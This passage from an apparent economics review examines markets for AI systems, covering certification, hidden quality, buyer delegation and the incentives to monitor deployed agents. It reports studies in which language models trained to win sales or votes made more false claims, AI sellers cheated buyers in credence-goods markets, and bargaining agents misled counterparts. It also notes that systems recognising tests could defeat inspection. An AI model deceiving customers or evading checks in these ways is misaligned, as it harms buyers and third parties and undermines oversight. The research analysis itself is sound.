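| 60% | 1.80 | 1.80 | 4.52 | Both low |
| 66% | 2.04 | 1.97 | 4.58 | One high, one low |
| 70% | 2.21 | 2.08 | 4.62 | Both high |

If no users understand at the start, a firm would turn down the reliable technology even if it were free. The market stays in the trap until about 65% of users understand, and both firms upgrade once the share reaches about 67%. So a modest improvement in what buyers know may have a large effect near these thresholds and none well below them.

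Zhang and colleagues attribute the trap to users' limited understanding, but I think this is only part of the cause, even within their model. Suppose there is no certification to buy, and write $A = \lambda v - \ell - c$ for the advantage that users perceive, net of the extra running cost. The threshold for upgrading then simplifies to

$$F_H = \frac{A}{3} + \frac{A^2}{18t}.$$

When $A$ is small compared with $t$, the firm keeps only about a third of the advantage, because price competition passes most of the rest to users. If every user in the worked case understood reliability perfectly, a firm would upgrade alone only if development cost less than $3.0 million, while society would gain from the upgrade at any cost up to $4.9 million. Better information therefore reduces underinvestment but doesn't eliminate it. Making it easier to switch providers doesn't help much, since halving $t$ raises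 the firm's cutoff only from $3.0 million to $3.4 million.

The model assumes that certificates never mislead and that a firm knows how reliable its system is. Both assumptions favour quality, but the second may not hold for a hidden objective that the developer can't read either. The model also assumes that users draw no conclusion from a missing certificate. This works against quality, because suspicious buyers would treat an uncertified system as unreliable and so give firms a stronger reason to certify. The game is played only once, so the model leaves out reputation.

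### When buyers can see the errors

Firms may neglect some kinds of quality even when buyers can observe them. *Pricing AI Model Accuracy* (Kumar, 2025) studies two firms whose systems make false positives (such as flagging an honest payment as fraud) and false negatives (missing a real fraud). Buyers and firms know each system's rates of both errors. Buyers differ in how much each kind of error costs them, and in the main case those who care most about false positives care least about false negatives. Each buyer chooses the system with the lowest total of price and expected error costs.

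Suppose firm 1 has the lower false-negative rate, by $m$, and firm 2 has the lower false-positive rate, by $n$. Firm 1 then charges $(2m+n)/3$ and earns

$$R_1 = \frac{(2m+n)^2}{9(m+n)}.$$

Kumar shows that firm 1's revenue rises when the firm extends its lead on the type of error where it is already better, and falls when it narrows its rival's lead on the other type. In one of his examples, each firm leads by 10 percentage points on one type of error, and firm 1 earns 0.050. If firm 1 cuts its false negatives by five points, it earns 0.071. If it cuts its false positives by five points instead, it wins more customers but earns only 0.046, because the products are now more alike and both firms have to charge less.

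Buyers have the opposite interest. The average buyer's cost, counting both price and errors, rises from 0.275 to 0.281 after the first improvement and falls to 0.244 after the second. Kumar treats improvements as free, so a firm in this model would refuse to fix a known weakness even at no cost. If one of the error rates were hidden, buyers could not reward an improvement in it.

This result applies to differentiated products in general, and it depends on buyers having opposed needs. When every buyer weighs the two errors equally, only total error matters. Most owners probably want an agent that does the assigned work, so misalignment seems closer to this simpler case, except that buyers can't see misalignment.

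### Training language models to win customers

The sellers discussed so far have only neglected quality, but an AI system that does the selling could also learn to mislead. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* by training two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts.

The sales task used 1,024 descriptions of electronic products from Amazon for training and another 1,024 for testing. A model wrote two pitches for each product. GPT-4o-mini played 20 simulated customers with different biographies, who each commented on both pitches and chose one. One training method taught the model to imitate the pitches that most customers preferred. A second method, text feedback, also taught it to predict the customers' comments. The customers saw only the pitches, so they couldn't check claims against the product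 description. A separate model, GPT-4o, did that afterwards.

The table gives El and Zou's results for text feedback. The gain is the trained model's win rate against its untrained version, minus 50%. The last two columns show the percentage of messages that the checking model flagged.

| Task and model | Gain in win rate (points) | Type of message flagged | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
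| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | Misrepresentation | 0.91% | 1.27% |
| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | Misrepresentation | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | Disinformation | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | Disinformation | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | Disinformation | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | Disinformation | 7.78% | 5.53% |

Deception usually rose, even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. One pitch for a watch case claimed that it was silicone, which the product description never mentioned. But the relative increases that El and Zou emphasise can be small in absolute terms. Llama's 14% rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches in 1,024. Their abstract pairs the 14% rise with a 6.3% increase in sales, but that sales increase came from the other training method, which raised misrepresentation by 5.7%.

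Deception also doesn't explain most of the gain in win rate. If all of Llama's flagged pitches had won, instead of half, the overall win rate would have risen by only 1.3 points, against an actual gain of 5.9. Even for Qwen's social media posts, the same calculation gives 2.4 points out of 7.5. Unless the checking model missed a lot of deception, training mostly improved messages that were honest or at least not clearly false, and the deception was a by-product. If so, a seller could remove much of the deception without losing many sales, but it may have little reason to, since its customers bear most of the harm.

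El and Zou repeated the experiment with simulated audiences described by age, income and similar attributes instead of biographies. Misrepresentation in sales rose by 18% on average across models and methods, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell slightly. The effect on sales therefore looks more robust than some of the others, though the baseline rate of misrepresentation was low.

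### Simulated customers and real ones

El and Zou also asked people to compare pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models. Participants preferred the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2%), close to what the simulation had predicted. This is decent evidence that the gain in appeal is real, but it is not evidence that people reward deception, because few of the pitches were deceptive and nobody bought, used or returned a product.

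Other studies also suggest that simulated audiences are better at ranking options overall than at predicting what a particular person will do. In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 people talked to four models, and the experiment was repeated with GPT-4o playing each participant. The simulated users reproduced the overall ranking of the models. But when shown the real conversations, they picked the participant's favourite only 40% of the time. Chance would give 25%, and the participants' own ratings identified the favourite 69% of the time.

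Simulated readers can also get the reasons for a choice wrong. *Grounding Language Models in Revealed Audience Behavior* (Jung and An, 2026) used 2,892 pairs of news headlines that a publisher had tested on real readers. When asked which headline it would click, an 8-billion-parameter model matched the readers 53.7% of the time, and 86.5% after training on click records. Without that training, it favoured headlines with question marks, which got fewer clicks from real readers. Claude Opus 5.5, a much stronger model, matched them 72.1% of the time when asked once. A seller that trains a system against simulated readers like these will partly fit it to the simulation's biases.

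Simulated customers are too patient, which is their most relevant error for sales. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) studied 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a verified payment. At several points in a sample of these conversations, a language model wrote the customer's next message, and Chen compared it with the real one. The simulations closely matched people who went on to buy. Among those who didn't buy, 25.1% of the real messages expressed resistance, compared with 13.5% of the simulated ones. After a sales pitch, simulated customers deliberated 75% of the time and real ones 45%. High-pressure selling would therefore look more effective in a simulation than it is.

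*Moloch's Bargain* provides some evidence about what appeals at first sight, but little about a market in which customers can walk away or find out later that a claim was false. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise fabricated claims. They also point out that the simulation becomes more realistic if buyers delegate their shopping to AI agents. Even then, much would depend on whether those agents check claims against other sources.

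### Repeat purchase, reputation and large customers

Simulated markets often leave out a real seller's main reason to be honest, which is to keep its customers. For example, *Evolving Deception* (2026) found that competing agents drifted towards deception in a simulated bidding arena, but it lists long-term reputation among the things the arena may not capture.

A simple calculation shows when repeat custom is enough. Suppose a seller earns a margin of $m$ per customer each month and can save another $g$ by secretly supplying lower quality. The customer notices with probability $d$ each month and then leaves for good. Let $\delta$ be the value today of a dollar earned next month, allowing for the chance that the customer leaves for some other reason. Honest supply is worth $m/(1-\delta)$, and cheating is worth $(m+g)/(1-\delta(1-d))$. Honesty pays if

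$$m \ge \frac{g(1-\delta)}{\delta d}.$$

With $\delta = 0.95$ and a saving of $10 a month, the seller needs a margin of $0.53 if customers always notice within the month, $5.26 if they notice 10% of the time, and about $53 if they notice 1% of the time. The margin acts as a reward for keeping a good reputation, as the economist Carl Shapiro argued in 1983. Intense price competition can therefore weaken the incentive to stay honest, because it removes the profit that a dishonest seller would lose.

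Customers can make detection more likely by talking to each other. If 1,000 customers each have a one-in-a-thousand chance of spotting a fault each month, at least one will spot it in 63% of months. Sharing reports probably works well for invented citations or deleted files, which a customer can recognise and describe. It works badly for an agent that quietly wastes computing capacity, because no customer has a faithful system to compare it with. Zhang and colleagues likewise expect reputations for AI to form slowly or inaccurately.

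Buyers also struggle to match a reputation to the right AI product, because developers replace models often and, as Gray Swan's results showed, models from the same company can differ widely in how often they cheat.

Large customers can check quality more easily than small ones. They can afford trials with thousands of tasks, and Zhang and colleagues note that business buyers often require audits or certification before they sign. Small customers may benefit from this testing too. If customers who test made up two-thirds of users in the worked case, at least one firm would build the reliable system, and anyone could then buy it without testing. This protection is weaker if the seller offers large customers a separate version, or if large customers test only their own kind of work. Even a careful buyer may not test for the right things if the people who use the system and those harmed by its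 mistakes are outside the group that chooses and pays for it.

### Do buyers pay more for reliable or safer models?

In the clearest test, *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams, with one, three or five failures. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams and win $0.50 for each success. Under the bidding rules, their best strategy was to bid what that chance was worth to them.

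Average bids were $0.27 after one failure, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, so people bid only slightly more for a more reliable tool. If they had expected the tool to succeed as often as in the demonstration, using it would have been worth $0.45, $0.35 and $0.25. Bids therefore fell by 6 cents while the value fell by 20. In the duopoly model, this would correspond to buyers acting on about 30% of the reliability gain, even though everyone had just seen the error rate. The comparison is rough, because success also depended on participants' own instructions to the tool and some people may have bid cautiously.

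Market data suggest that many customers are willing to pay for better models, but do not show exactly what they are paying for. *State of AI* (2026), a study of usage on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, found only a weak relationship between price and use. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was heavily used at $1.96 per million tokens (pieces of text), while a small Qwen model at $0.05 got little use. The study attributes this to a preference for quality and reliability, but the pattern could equally reflect greater ability, a familiar brand or software that customers had already built around the model.

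Prices track quality that outsiders can measure. Across 20 models in September and October 2026, *Beyond Questions* (2026) found a correlation of 0.69 between factual knowledge scores and the logarithm of price. There were large exceptions. For example, DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.340 at $0.42 per million tokens, while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.213 at $5.00. Buyers may have had good reasons other than factual knowledge to choose the more expensive model.

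People's stated priorities are a poor guide to what they reward. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, analysed 1,396 people's ratings of 29,347 AI responses. Participants rated the importance of factual responses at an average of 89 out of 100 and safety at 81. Yet features the survey had not asked about, such as length and formatting, were at least as strongly associated with their ratings as text measures of the qualities they had named. People who prioritised a quality still tended to favour models that other participants perceived as strong on it. They may well have been rewarding perceived factuality, which helps an honest seller only if its answers also look more factual.

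Buyers can even be willing to pay more for a worse system. Participants in PRISM-X said they would pay $0.43 a week more for a model trained on their own earlier ratings than for the standard one. But training on people's ratings also made models more sycophantic (more likely to flatter and agree). Participants rated more sycophantic conversations higher, even when Kirk and colleagues controlled for length and other traits. The bids were hypothetical, and participants rewarded specific, tailored answers more than flattery. Still, a company that followed these preferences would have a commercial reason to supply some flattery as well.

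None of these studies measures how much customers value alignment itself, for example by asking them to choose between two equally capable agents, one that cheats in 1% of runs and one that cheats in 8%.

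## How do people choose among AI systems of unknown quality?

In the duopoly model, a fixed share of users understand information about reliability and everyone else ignores it. Real buyers may fall between these two groups, for example by using a rating to pick a system but not to decide whether to use AI at all. Erlei and colleagues tested how 330 participants responded in a simulated market where some AI systems were much worse than they looked.

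### The experiment

Each participant made 30 decisions, ten in each of three tasks: deciding whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. Each time, participants could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. A correct answer earned 30 coins, worth about $0.10, and participants learned after every decision whether the answer was right.

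Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad systems 15%. Every system had two ratings, for its accuracy in tests and the quality of its training data. Good systems scored high on both. Bad systems always had poor data, but one in three still had a high accuracy rating, like a product that does well on a benchmark but badly in use.

The researchers varied how many of the ten systems were bad (three, six or nine) and what participants could see (only names, the accuracy ratings, or both ratings). For each number of bad systems, 50 participants saw only names and 50 saw the accuracy ratings. Another 30 saw both ratings in a market with nine bad systems. Participants knew that the share of bad systems stayed constant but not what it was, although those who saw accuracy ratings could infer it from the number of low ones. New systems replaced the old ones after every decision, so nobody could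 find a good system and keep using it.

### The rational benchmark

Based on earlier studies, Erlei and colleagues assumed that people working alone would be right about 55% of the time. Somebody who wants to maximise expected earnings should then delegate only if the chosen system is likely to do better than that. If $q$ is the probability that the chosen system is good, delegating pays when

$$0.9q + 0.15(1-q) > 0.55, \quad \text{or} \quad q > 0.533.$$

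For a participant who sees only names, $q$ is simply the share of good systems. A participant who sees accuracy ratings should ignore every system with a low one, because only bad systems have them. Let $\lambda$ be the share of bad systems and $b$ the share of those with a high rating (one third here). By Bayes' rule, a system with a high rating is good with probability

$$q = \frac{1-\lambda}{(1-\lambda) + \lambda b}.$$

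With six bad systems, the ratings raise $q$ from 40% to 67%, which turns delegation from a losing choice into a winning one. The table shows the expected accuracy of a sensible pick in each market, calculated from these figures. It also shows the share of delegations that went to bad systems, taken from the published version of *How Information Asymmetries About AI System Capabilities Affect Market Outcomes and Adoption* (2026).

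| Bad systems out of ten | Participants saw | Expected accuracy of a sensible pick | Better choice | Delegations to bad systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Names only | 67.5% | Delegate | 32.1% |
| 3 | Accuracy | 80.6% | Delegate | 5.5% |
| 6 | Names only | 45.0% | Decide alone | 56.6% |
| 6 | Accuracy | 65.0% | Delegate | 34.6% |
| 9 | Names only | 22.5% | Decide alone | 92.2% |
| 9 | Accuracy | 33.8% | Decide alone | 84.5% |
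| 9 | Accuracy and data quality | 90.0% | Delegate | 7.7% |

The same formula shows how good a rating has to be to make delegation worthwhile. If three out of ten systems are bad, people should delegate even without a rating. If six are bad, the rating has to expose at least 42% of them, and if nine are bad, about 90%. The accuracy rating exposed 67%, which was enough with six bad systems but well short of enough with nine.

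### What participants did

Participants delegated less when more systems were bad, but they adjusted far too little. Pooling those who saw only names with those who saw accuracy ratings, they delegated about 60% of decisions with three bad systems, 48% with six and 33% with nine. An average participant should have delegated everything in the first of these markets and nothing in the last. (Some people were better than 55% at a task, so the ideal rates for the whole group are a little less extreme.)

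Accuracy ratings did not significantly affect how often people delegated. This is most surprising when there were six bad systems, because the ratings should have changed the decision.

Mistaken beliefs seem to be part of the explanation. When the researchers asked how many systems were bad, participants guessed too high in the market with three bad systems and too low in the markets with six and nine, and their guesses did not improve significantly over time. Beliefs appear to matter for delegation. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) found that people who believed more strongly in an AI's accuracy were more likely to hand decisions over to it.

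Some of this failure to learn is excusable. In a market with three bad systems, ten blind delegations would produce about seven correct answers on average, compared with about two in a market with nine, so participants could have told those markets apart fairly quickly. But with six bad systems, a blind delegation succeeds 45% of the time, against 55% for a person working alone. Detecting that difference reliably would take roughly 150 delegations, and participants had only 30 decisions. Real buyers who judge a market by their own occasional purchases would face the same problem.

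Participants were much better at using the ratings to choose a system. With six bad systems in the market, the share of delegations that went to bad ones fell from 56.6% to 34.6%. With nine, the share was 84.5%. Erlei and colleagues consider these shares 15 and 55 percentage points too high, and conclude that people used the ratings less effectively when bad systems were common. But they seem to be using the wrong comparison. Someone who picks at random among the highly rated systems will choose a bad one 33% of the time with six bad systems and 75% of the time with nine. By that standard, participants did about as well as possible with six bad systems and were about ten points off with nine. The ratings helped less with nine mainly because they were less informative.

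The accuracy ratings raised earnings by 36 coins per ten decisions with three bad systems and by 24 with six, which is about one extra correct answer in ten. With nine bad systems, the gain was a statistically insignificant 8 coins. In Erlei and colleagues' regression, going from three bad systems to six lowered earnings by 39 coins per ten decisions when participants had no ratings. Participants with ratings and six bad systems earned 14 coins less than those with no ratings and three bad systems. This suggests that the ratings made up for nearly two-thirds of the loss, which is slightly weaker than the paper's claim that partial disclosure was strong enough to offset a doubling of the share of bad systems.

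Full disclosure produced the largest gain, 91 coins per ten decisions. But although people could identify a system that was right 90% of the time, they delegated only 57.7% of decisions. Over the 30 decisions, they earned an average of 147 coins less than they would have by always delegating to a good system, a loss of nearly 20%.

Erlei and colleagues suggest overconfidence, a desire for control and lingering distrust of AI as possible reasons, but the experiment can't separate them. Some participants may also not have believed, or not have realised, that two high ratings meant 90% accuracy. People's general willingness to take risks did not explain how often they delegated. Those who were more familiar with a task or more interested in technology delegated less.

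### What the experiment leaves out

The sellers in this market are a list of AI systems that don't set prices, improve their products or leave. Buyers who use a system give up only the chance to answer alone. The experiment therefore shows how buyers respond to hidden quality, but not whether good sellers would stay in the market, which is the main issue in Akerlof's model.

The results give some idea of what sellers would gain from better quality. With accuracy ratings and three bad systems, each good system received about seven times as many delegations as each bad one. The ratio fell to 2.8 with six bad systems and 1.7 with nine, so the reward for quality was weakest where bad systems were most common. A seller could also win customers by raising its test accuracy without making the system any better in use. When six systems were bad, a third of those had high ratings. If that share rose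 above 58%, an average person would do better to ignore the AI systems.

Quality in this experiment means accuracy, and participants found out immediately whether each answer was right, which makes the systems experience goods. The bad ones were also easy to recognise once used, since a coin toss would beat them on a yes-or-no question. Such feedback would not reveal wasted computing capacity, so people would presumably learn even less about a market where systems wasted different amounts.

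*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) comes closer to testing misalignment. Human customers bought from experts who knew what the customer needed and could profit by cheating. The experts could serve customers themselves or delegate to a language model, and in some versions of the experiment they could choose the model's objective. The two most popular objectives were maximising the expert's own profit and maximising the combined gains of expert and customer. When customers could see the objective, experts whose models maximised combined gains strongly outcompeted both experts who didn't delegate and those with self-interested models, and the market did better than one with only humans. That improvement disappeared when customers couldn't see the objective.

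This gives some reason to expect that buyers would make good use of reliable information about an AI system's objective. But in this experiment the objective was an instruction that an expert had selected, and the experimenter revealed it truthfully. A real seller might misdescribe its system's objective or not know it.

### Does an AI agent buy better than a person?

An AI agent that shops for its owner could read every test report and would not insist on doing the work itself. *Artificial Shoppers and Attention Competition* (2026) models such an agent and finds that delegation removes the mistakes people make when comparing products, although the benefit to consumers still depends on how firms change their prices. The model assumes, however, that the agent recognises the product that is truly best for its owner, so it does not cover the harder case in which the agent cannot see quality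 either.

Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, used copies of GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, as the buyers and sellers in a credence-goods market. Each market had four sellers and four buyers. A buyer was equally likely to have a large or a small problem, and only the seller knew which. A major treatment cost the seller 6 and solved either problem. A minor one cost 2 and solved only the small problem. A solved problem was worth 10 to the buyer, and a buyer who stayed out of the market received 1.6. Sellers posted a price for each treatment before buyers chose.

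The study compared three sets of rules:

- With no rule, a seller could provide the minor treatment and charge for the major one.
- Under verifiability, the buyer could see which treatment it had received and paid the price of that one, but the seller could still undertreat by giving the minor treatment for a large problem.
- Under liability, the seller had to solve the problem, although it could still overcharge.

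In theory, a self-interested seller under no rule always gives the minor treatment and charges the higher price. Competition drives that price down to 3, so the buyer's expected gain is 0.5 × 10 − 3 = 2. Verifiability should work much better because buyers can infer a seller's intentions from its prices. A seller that charges 3 and 7 earns a margin of 1 on either treatment and has no reason to give the wrong one. Buyers should insist on equal margins, which raises their expected gain to 5.

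GPT-5.1 did not follow this reasoning. When each market ran only once, with no rule and no instruction about objectives, sellers charged about 5 and 8 and always intended to cheat. Buyers sensibly stayed out. Under verifiability, the same sellers charged about 4 and 7, which made the minor treatment more profitable. Every buyer bought, even though a buyer could expect to gain only 1, less than by staying out. Liability also brought every buyer into the market, because it ruled out unsolved problems.

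Erlei and Meub then ran markets for 16 rounds, without the liability rule. Prices fell and most buyers entered, but cheating continued. The table compares these markets with a 2011 experiment in which Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter had people play both buyers and sellers. The net value of a purchase is calculated from the prices and undertreatment rates, assuming that half of all problems are large. The AI sellers had no stated objective.

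| Market | Large problems undertreated (people / AI) | Average price paid (people / AI) | Net value of a purchase to the buyer (people / AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule, anonymous sellers | 73% / 100% | 5.35 / 4.66 | 1.0 / 0.4 |
| No rule, identifiable sellers | 64% / 87% | 5.80 / 4.63 | 1.0 / 1.0 |
| Verifiability, anonymous sellers | 53% / 100% | 5.19 / 2.70 | 2.2 / 2.3 |
| Verifiability, identifiable sellers | 36% / 99% | 5.58 / 2.89 | 2.6 / 2.1 |

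On these figures, AI buyers did no better overall than people, since they paid less but were cheated more. With no rule, both groups would have done better on average by staying out and taking the 1.6. The AI buyers also tended to choose the same seller. With no rule and anonymous sellers, an active seller served about three of the four buyers, compared with 1.5 in the human markets.

When Erlei and Meub told sellers to maximise their own profit and applied no rule, buyers earned $160 in total over 16 rounds if sellers were anonymous and only $55 if buyers could recognise them. Much of this difference seems to come from which problems buyers happened to have in the simulation, so it is weak evidence that reputation harms buyers. Sellers undertreated essentially every large problem in both versions, so a purchase could pay off only if the buyer's problem was small. Prices and earnings imply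 that about 69% of purchases solved the problem with anonymous sellers and 48% with identifiable ones. The figures on prices and cheating are more informative, and they show that being able to recognise a dishonest seller did little to make sellers honest.

The sellers' objective mattered far more. With no rule and anonymous sellers, undertreatment fell from nearly 100% to 2% when sellers were instructed to care only about fairness, and to 6% when they were instructed to maximise the combined gains of both sides. However, sellers who maximised combined gains charged so little that they lost money on average, which a real firm could not keep doing.

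AI buyers showed a different weakness in another simulated market, *Magentic Marketplace* (2025). They strongly favoured the first offer they received, so a seller's response speed had 10 to 30 times as much influence as its quality. A dishonest seller could exploit this by replying first, without making any false claim.

AI buyers can do well when the fact hidden from them is the seller's price limit. *Used Car Salesbots?* (Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen, 2026) had five language models bargain with copies of themselves over goods such as rice and soap. Sometimes one side knew the other's limit, the worst price it would accept, while the other side knew only a range. In those cases the uninformed side got the better deal, contrary to what theory predicts. Uninformed buyers captured between 58% and 70% of the available gain, because they opened with tough offers while informed sellers conceded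 too much. The informed agents tried to mislead, scoring about 1 out of 4 for honesty.

That advantage may not last if sellers train their agents for profit. When a small model, Qwen3-8B, was trained to earn more as a seller, it got better prices and became less honest. After one version of the training, the average price was above the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyer lost money by trading. Tough opening offers also do little to protect buyers from hidden faults, since a buyer can get a low price on a system that doesn't do what the buyer wants.

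People who shop through an AI agent must also choose the agent, and they may not be able to judge its quality. In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), agents traded the belongings of 69 employees, some represented by Claude Opus 4.5 and some by the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet participants rated the fairness of the two models' deals almost identically, at 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one of the two mixed-model markets and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their results with Opus and 11 preferred those with Haiku, a split that could easily arise by chance.

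## Does it pay a firm to monitor the AI it deploys?

A buyer who can't judge an AI system from ratings or ordinary use can pay to inspect it before purchase or monitor it afterwards. Whether this is worth the money depends on how likely the system is to be bad, which in turn depends on how often sellers expect buyers to check.

### The inspection game

Suppose a seller can save $2,000 by skipping safety work on a system. A system without that work will cost its buyer $50,000. The buyer can pay $1,000 for an inspection that detects the missing work half the time and so avoids the loss. A seller who is caught loses $20,000, for example through cancelled contracts. Both sides know these figures, but only the seller knows whether it did the work, and it has to decide whether to do it before learning whether the buyer will inspect.

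If every seller did the safety work, no buyer would pay for an inspection. But if no buyer inspected, every seller would skip the work. The only equilibrium is a mixture, in which some sellers skip the work and some buyers inspect. Let $q$ be the share of systems that are bad and $p$ the share of purchases that buyers inspect. Buyers are willing to do either only if an inspection saves exactly what it costs, and sellers only if the expected penalty equals the saving:

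$$q \times 0.5 \times 50{,}000 = 1{,}000, \qquad p \times 0.5 \times 20{,}000 = 2{,}000.$$

So 4% of systems are bad and buyers inspect 20% of purchases. Nobody has to choose at random, as long as one buyer in five inspects and sellers can't tell which ones do.

More generally, if an inspection costs $k$ and catches a share $d$ of bad systems, the buyer's loss is $L$, the seller's saving is $g$ and its penalty is $F$, then

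$$q = \frac{k}{dL}, \qquad p = \frac{g}{dF}.$$

The penalty doesn't appear in the formula for $q$. A larger penalty makes sellers more careful at first, but buyers respond by inspecting less, until sellers are as willing to skip the work as before. The political scientist George Tsebelis made the same argument about crime and policing in 1989.

| Change | Bad systems | Purchases inspected | Buyer's expected cost per purchase |
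|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4% | 20% | $2,000 |
| Penalty rises to $40,000 | 4% | 10% | $2,000 |
| Inspection costs $500 | 2% | 20% | $1,000 |
| Inspection catches 80% | 2.5% | 12.5% | $1,250 |

Doubling the penalty even puts slightly more bad systems into use (3.8% of purchases instead of 3.6%), because buyers catch fewer of them. Cheaper or more accurate inspection does reduce the share of bad systems, because sellers know that buyers would otherwise inspect more.

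The result about penalties assumes that buyers don't receive the penalty and can't commit to a rate of inspection. If the buyer did receive the penalty, catching a bad system would be worth $70,000 instead of $50,000, the bad share would fall to 2.9%, and doubling the penalty would lower it to 2.2%. A buyer who could credibly promise to inspect slightly more than 20% of purchases would deter every seller, at a cost of about $200 per purchase instead of $2,000. But once all sellers behave, each $1,000 inspection looks like a waste. A long contract with an outside auditor might solve this. A larger penalty would then help, because the buyer could promise fewer inspections.

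Inspection also has to catch at least 10% of bad systems to deter sellers from skipping the safety work. Below that rate, the expected penalty is less than $2,000 even when every buyer inspects, so every seller skips it. The share of bad systems rises from 20% just above the threshold to 100% just below it. AI systems that recognise most tests could push the catch rate below 10%.

### When other people bear most of the loss

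The buyer in the inspection game bears the whole loss from a bad system. A deployed AI agent can also harm third parties, and its owner has less reason to pay to prevent that harm.

Suppose an agent has a 2% chance each year of causing an accident that would cost its owner $1 million and other people $4 million. Monitoring costs $30,000 a year and prevents 80% of these accidents. The owner knows all of this. Monitoring saves the owner an expected 0.8 × 0.02 × $1 million = $16,000 a year, so the owner declines it. Across everyone affected, it saves an expected $80,000, so society would gain $50,000 a year from buying it.

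At this price, the owner will monitor only if the risk is above 3.75%, while monitoring is worthwhile for society at any risk above 0.75%. At a risk of 2%, the owner would monitor if it bore at least 37.5% of the total loss instead of 20%. The usual argument for liability is that raising the owner's share of the loss in this way gives it a reason to monitor. Monitoring can also affect people through the wider economy, as it does through wages in Pinter's model.

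Whether to deploy the agent at all is a separate decision. Suppose the agent saves its owner $60,000 a year in labour, after running costs.

| Owner's choice | Owner's expected gain | Expected harm to others | Expected gain to society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't deploy | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| Deploy without monitoring | $40,000 | $80,000 | −$40,000 |
| Deploy with monitoring | $26,000 | $16,000 | $10,000 |

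The owner's best choice is the only option that leaves society worse off. If the owner had to bear the full $5 million, it would deploy and monitor the agent.

### Cheap automation and expensive checking

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that unchecked deployment will become common because the cost of automating work is falling much faster than the cost of checking it. In their model, tasks differ in how hard they are to automate, $i$, and in how long an error takes to show, $t$. The costs of automating a task and of checking the result are

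$$c_A = \frac{i}{K}, \qquad c_H = \frac{wt}{S},$$

where $K$ is computing power (together with the knowledge that makes it useful), $w$ is the wage and $S$ is the checker's experience. A firm automates a task if $c_A$ is below the wage, and can afford to check it if $c_H$ is below a budget $B$. Tasks that meet both conditions are safe to automate. The dangerous ones are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Firms know which tasks are which, but nobody knows whether a particular piece of unchecked work is sound until $t$ has passed.

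Suppose that checkers earn $100 an hour and have experience of 10, and that the firm will spend up to $500 on checking a task. It can afford to check tasks whose errors show up within 50 hours. Doubling $K$ doubles the range of tasks worth automating, until that range covers all tasks, but does not change the 50-hour limit.

The formula probably overstates the cost of checking slow tasks. It counts the checker's wage for the whole time until an error would show, on the grounds that the checker is responsible for the outcome until then. But a firm can wait a year for a result without paying someone to watch the whole time.

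Catalini and colleagues also expect checking to become more expensive. People gain experience by doing routine work, so if AI takes over half of that work and nobody replaces the lost practice, experience eventually halves and the limit in the example drops to 25 hours. This conclusion assumes a fixed wage. Elsewhere they consider the case where wages rise faster than experience. More experienced experts then check faster but cost more per task, so losing experience would make checking cheaper. They don't estimate which case is realistic.

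#### Is unchecked deployment privately rational?

The central claim is that firms will profit from deploying agents they can't afford to check. But in the model's production equation, agents' work counts towards output only if it is checked. Unchecked agents use resources and produce nothing of value, so it isn't obvious why a firm would pay to run them.

The problem also affects the firm's choice of checking budget. Catalini and colleagues first write down a profit function that includes revenue, and revenue depends on the share of agents' work that the firm checks. When they solve for the budget, however, they leave revenue out and have the firm minimise

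$$C(B) + \ell(1-\tau)(1-s(B))L.$$

Here $C(B)$ is spending on checks, $s(B)$ is the share of work checked, $L$ is the amount of work that agents do, $\tau$ is how well aligned they are (from 0 to 1) and $\ell$ is what the firm pays per unit of harm. If $\ell$ is zero, the firm spends as little on checks as it can. Putting revenue $R$ back in gives a different condition for the best budget:

$$C'(B) = \left[\frac{\partial R}{\partial s} + \ell(1-\tau)L\right]s'(B).$$

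If customers pay only for checked work, a firm may check much of what its AI agents do even if it never pays for the harm they cause. Suppose the agents' work would sell for $1 million if all of it were checked. Spending $100,000 to raise the checked share from 40% to 60% would bring in another $200,000.

Assuming that customers pay the same for unchecked work as for checked work repairs the argument, because $\partial R/\partial s$ is then zero and the original result follows. Catalini and colleagues do describe unchecked output this way in words: it earns revenue and looks like sound output until its faults appear. So a high cost of checking isn't enough. Customers must also be unable to tell whether the firm checked, and the firm must escape much of the eventual loss. The owner in the earlier example meets these conditions, since it gets the full $60,000 saving whether or not it monitors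 and bears only a fifth of the loss from any accident.

Two further results seem more robust. Firms in the model monitor less when their agents are better aligned, which partly offsets the benefit of better alignment. In the earlier example, halving the risk of an accident to 1% would halve the value of monitoring to the owner, from $16,000 to $8,000. Monitoring also produces tools and experience that other firms can use. A firm that paid for all the damage its own agents did would still ignore the benefit to others, so it would monitor less than is best for society.

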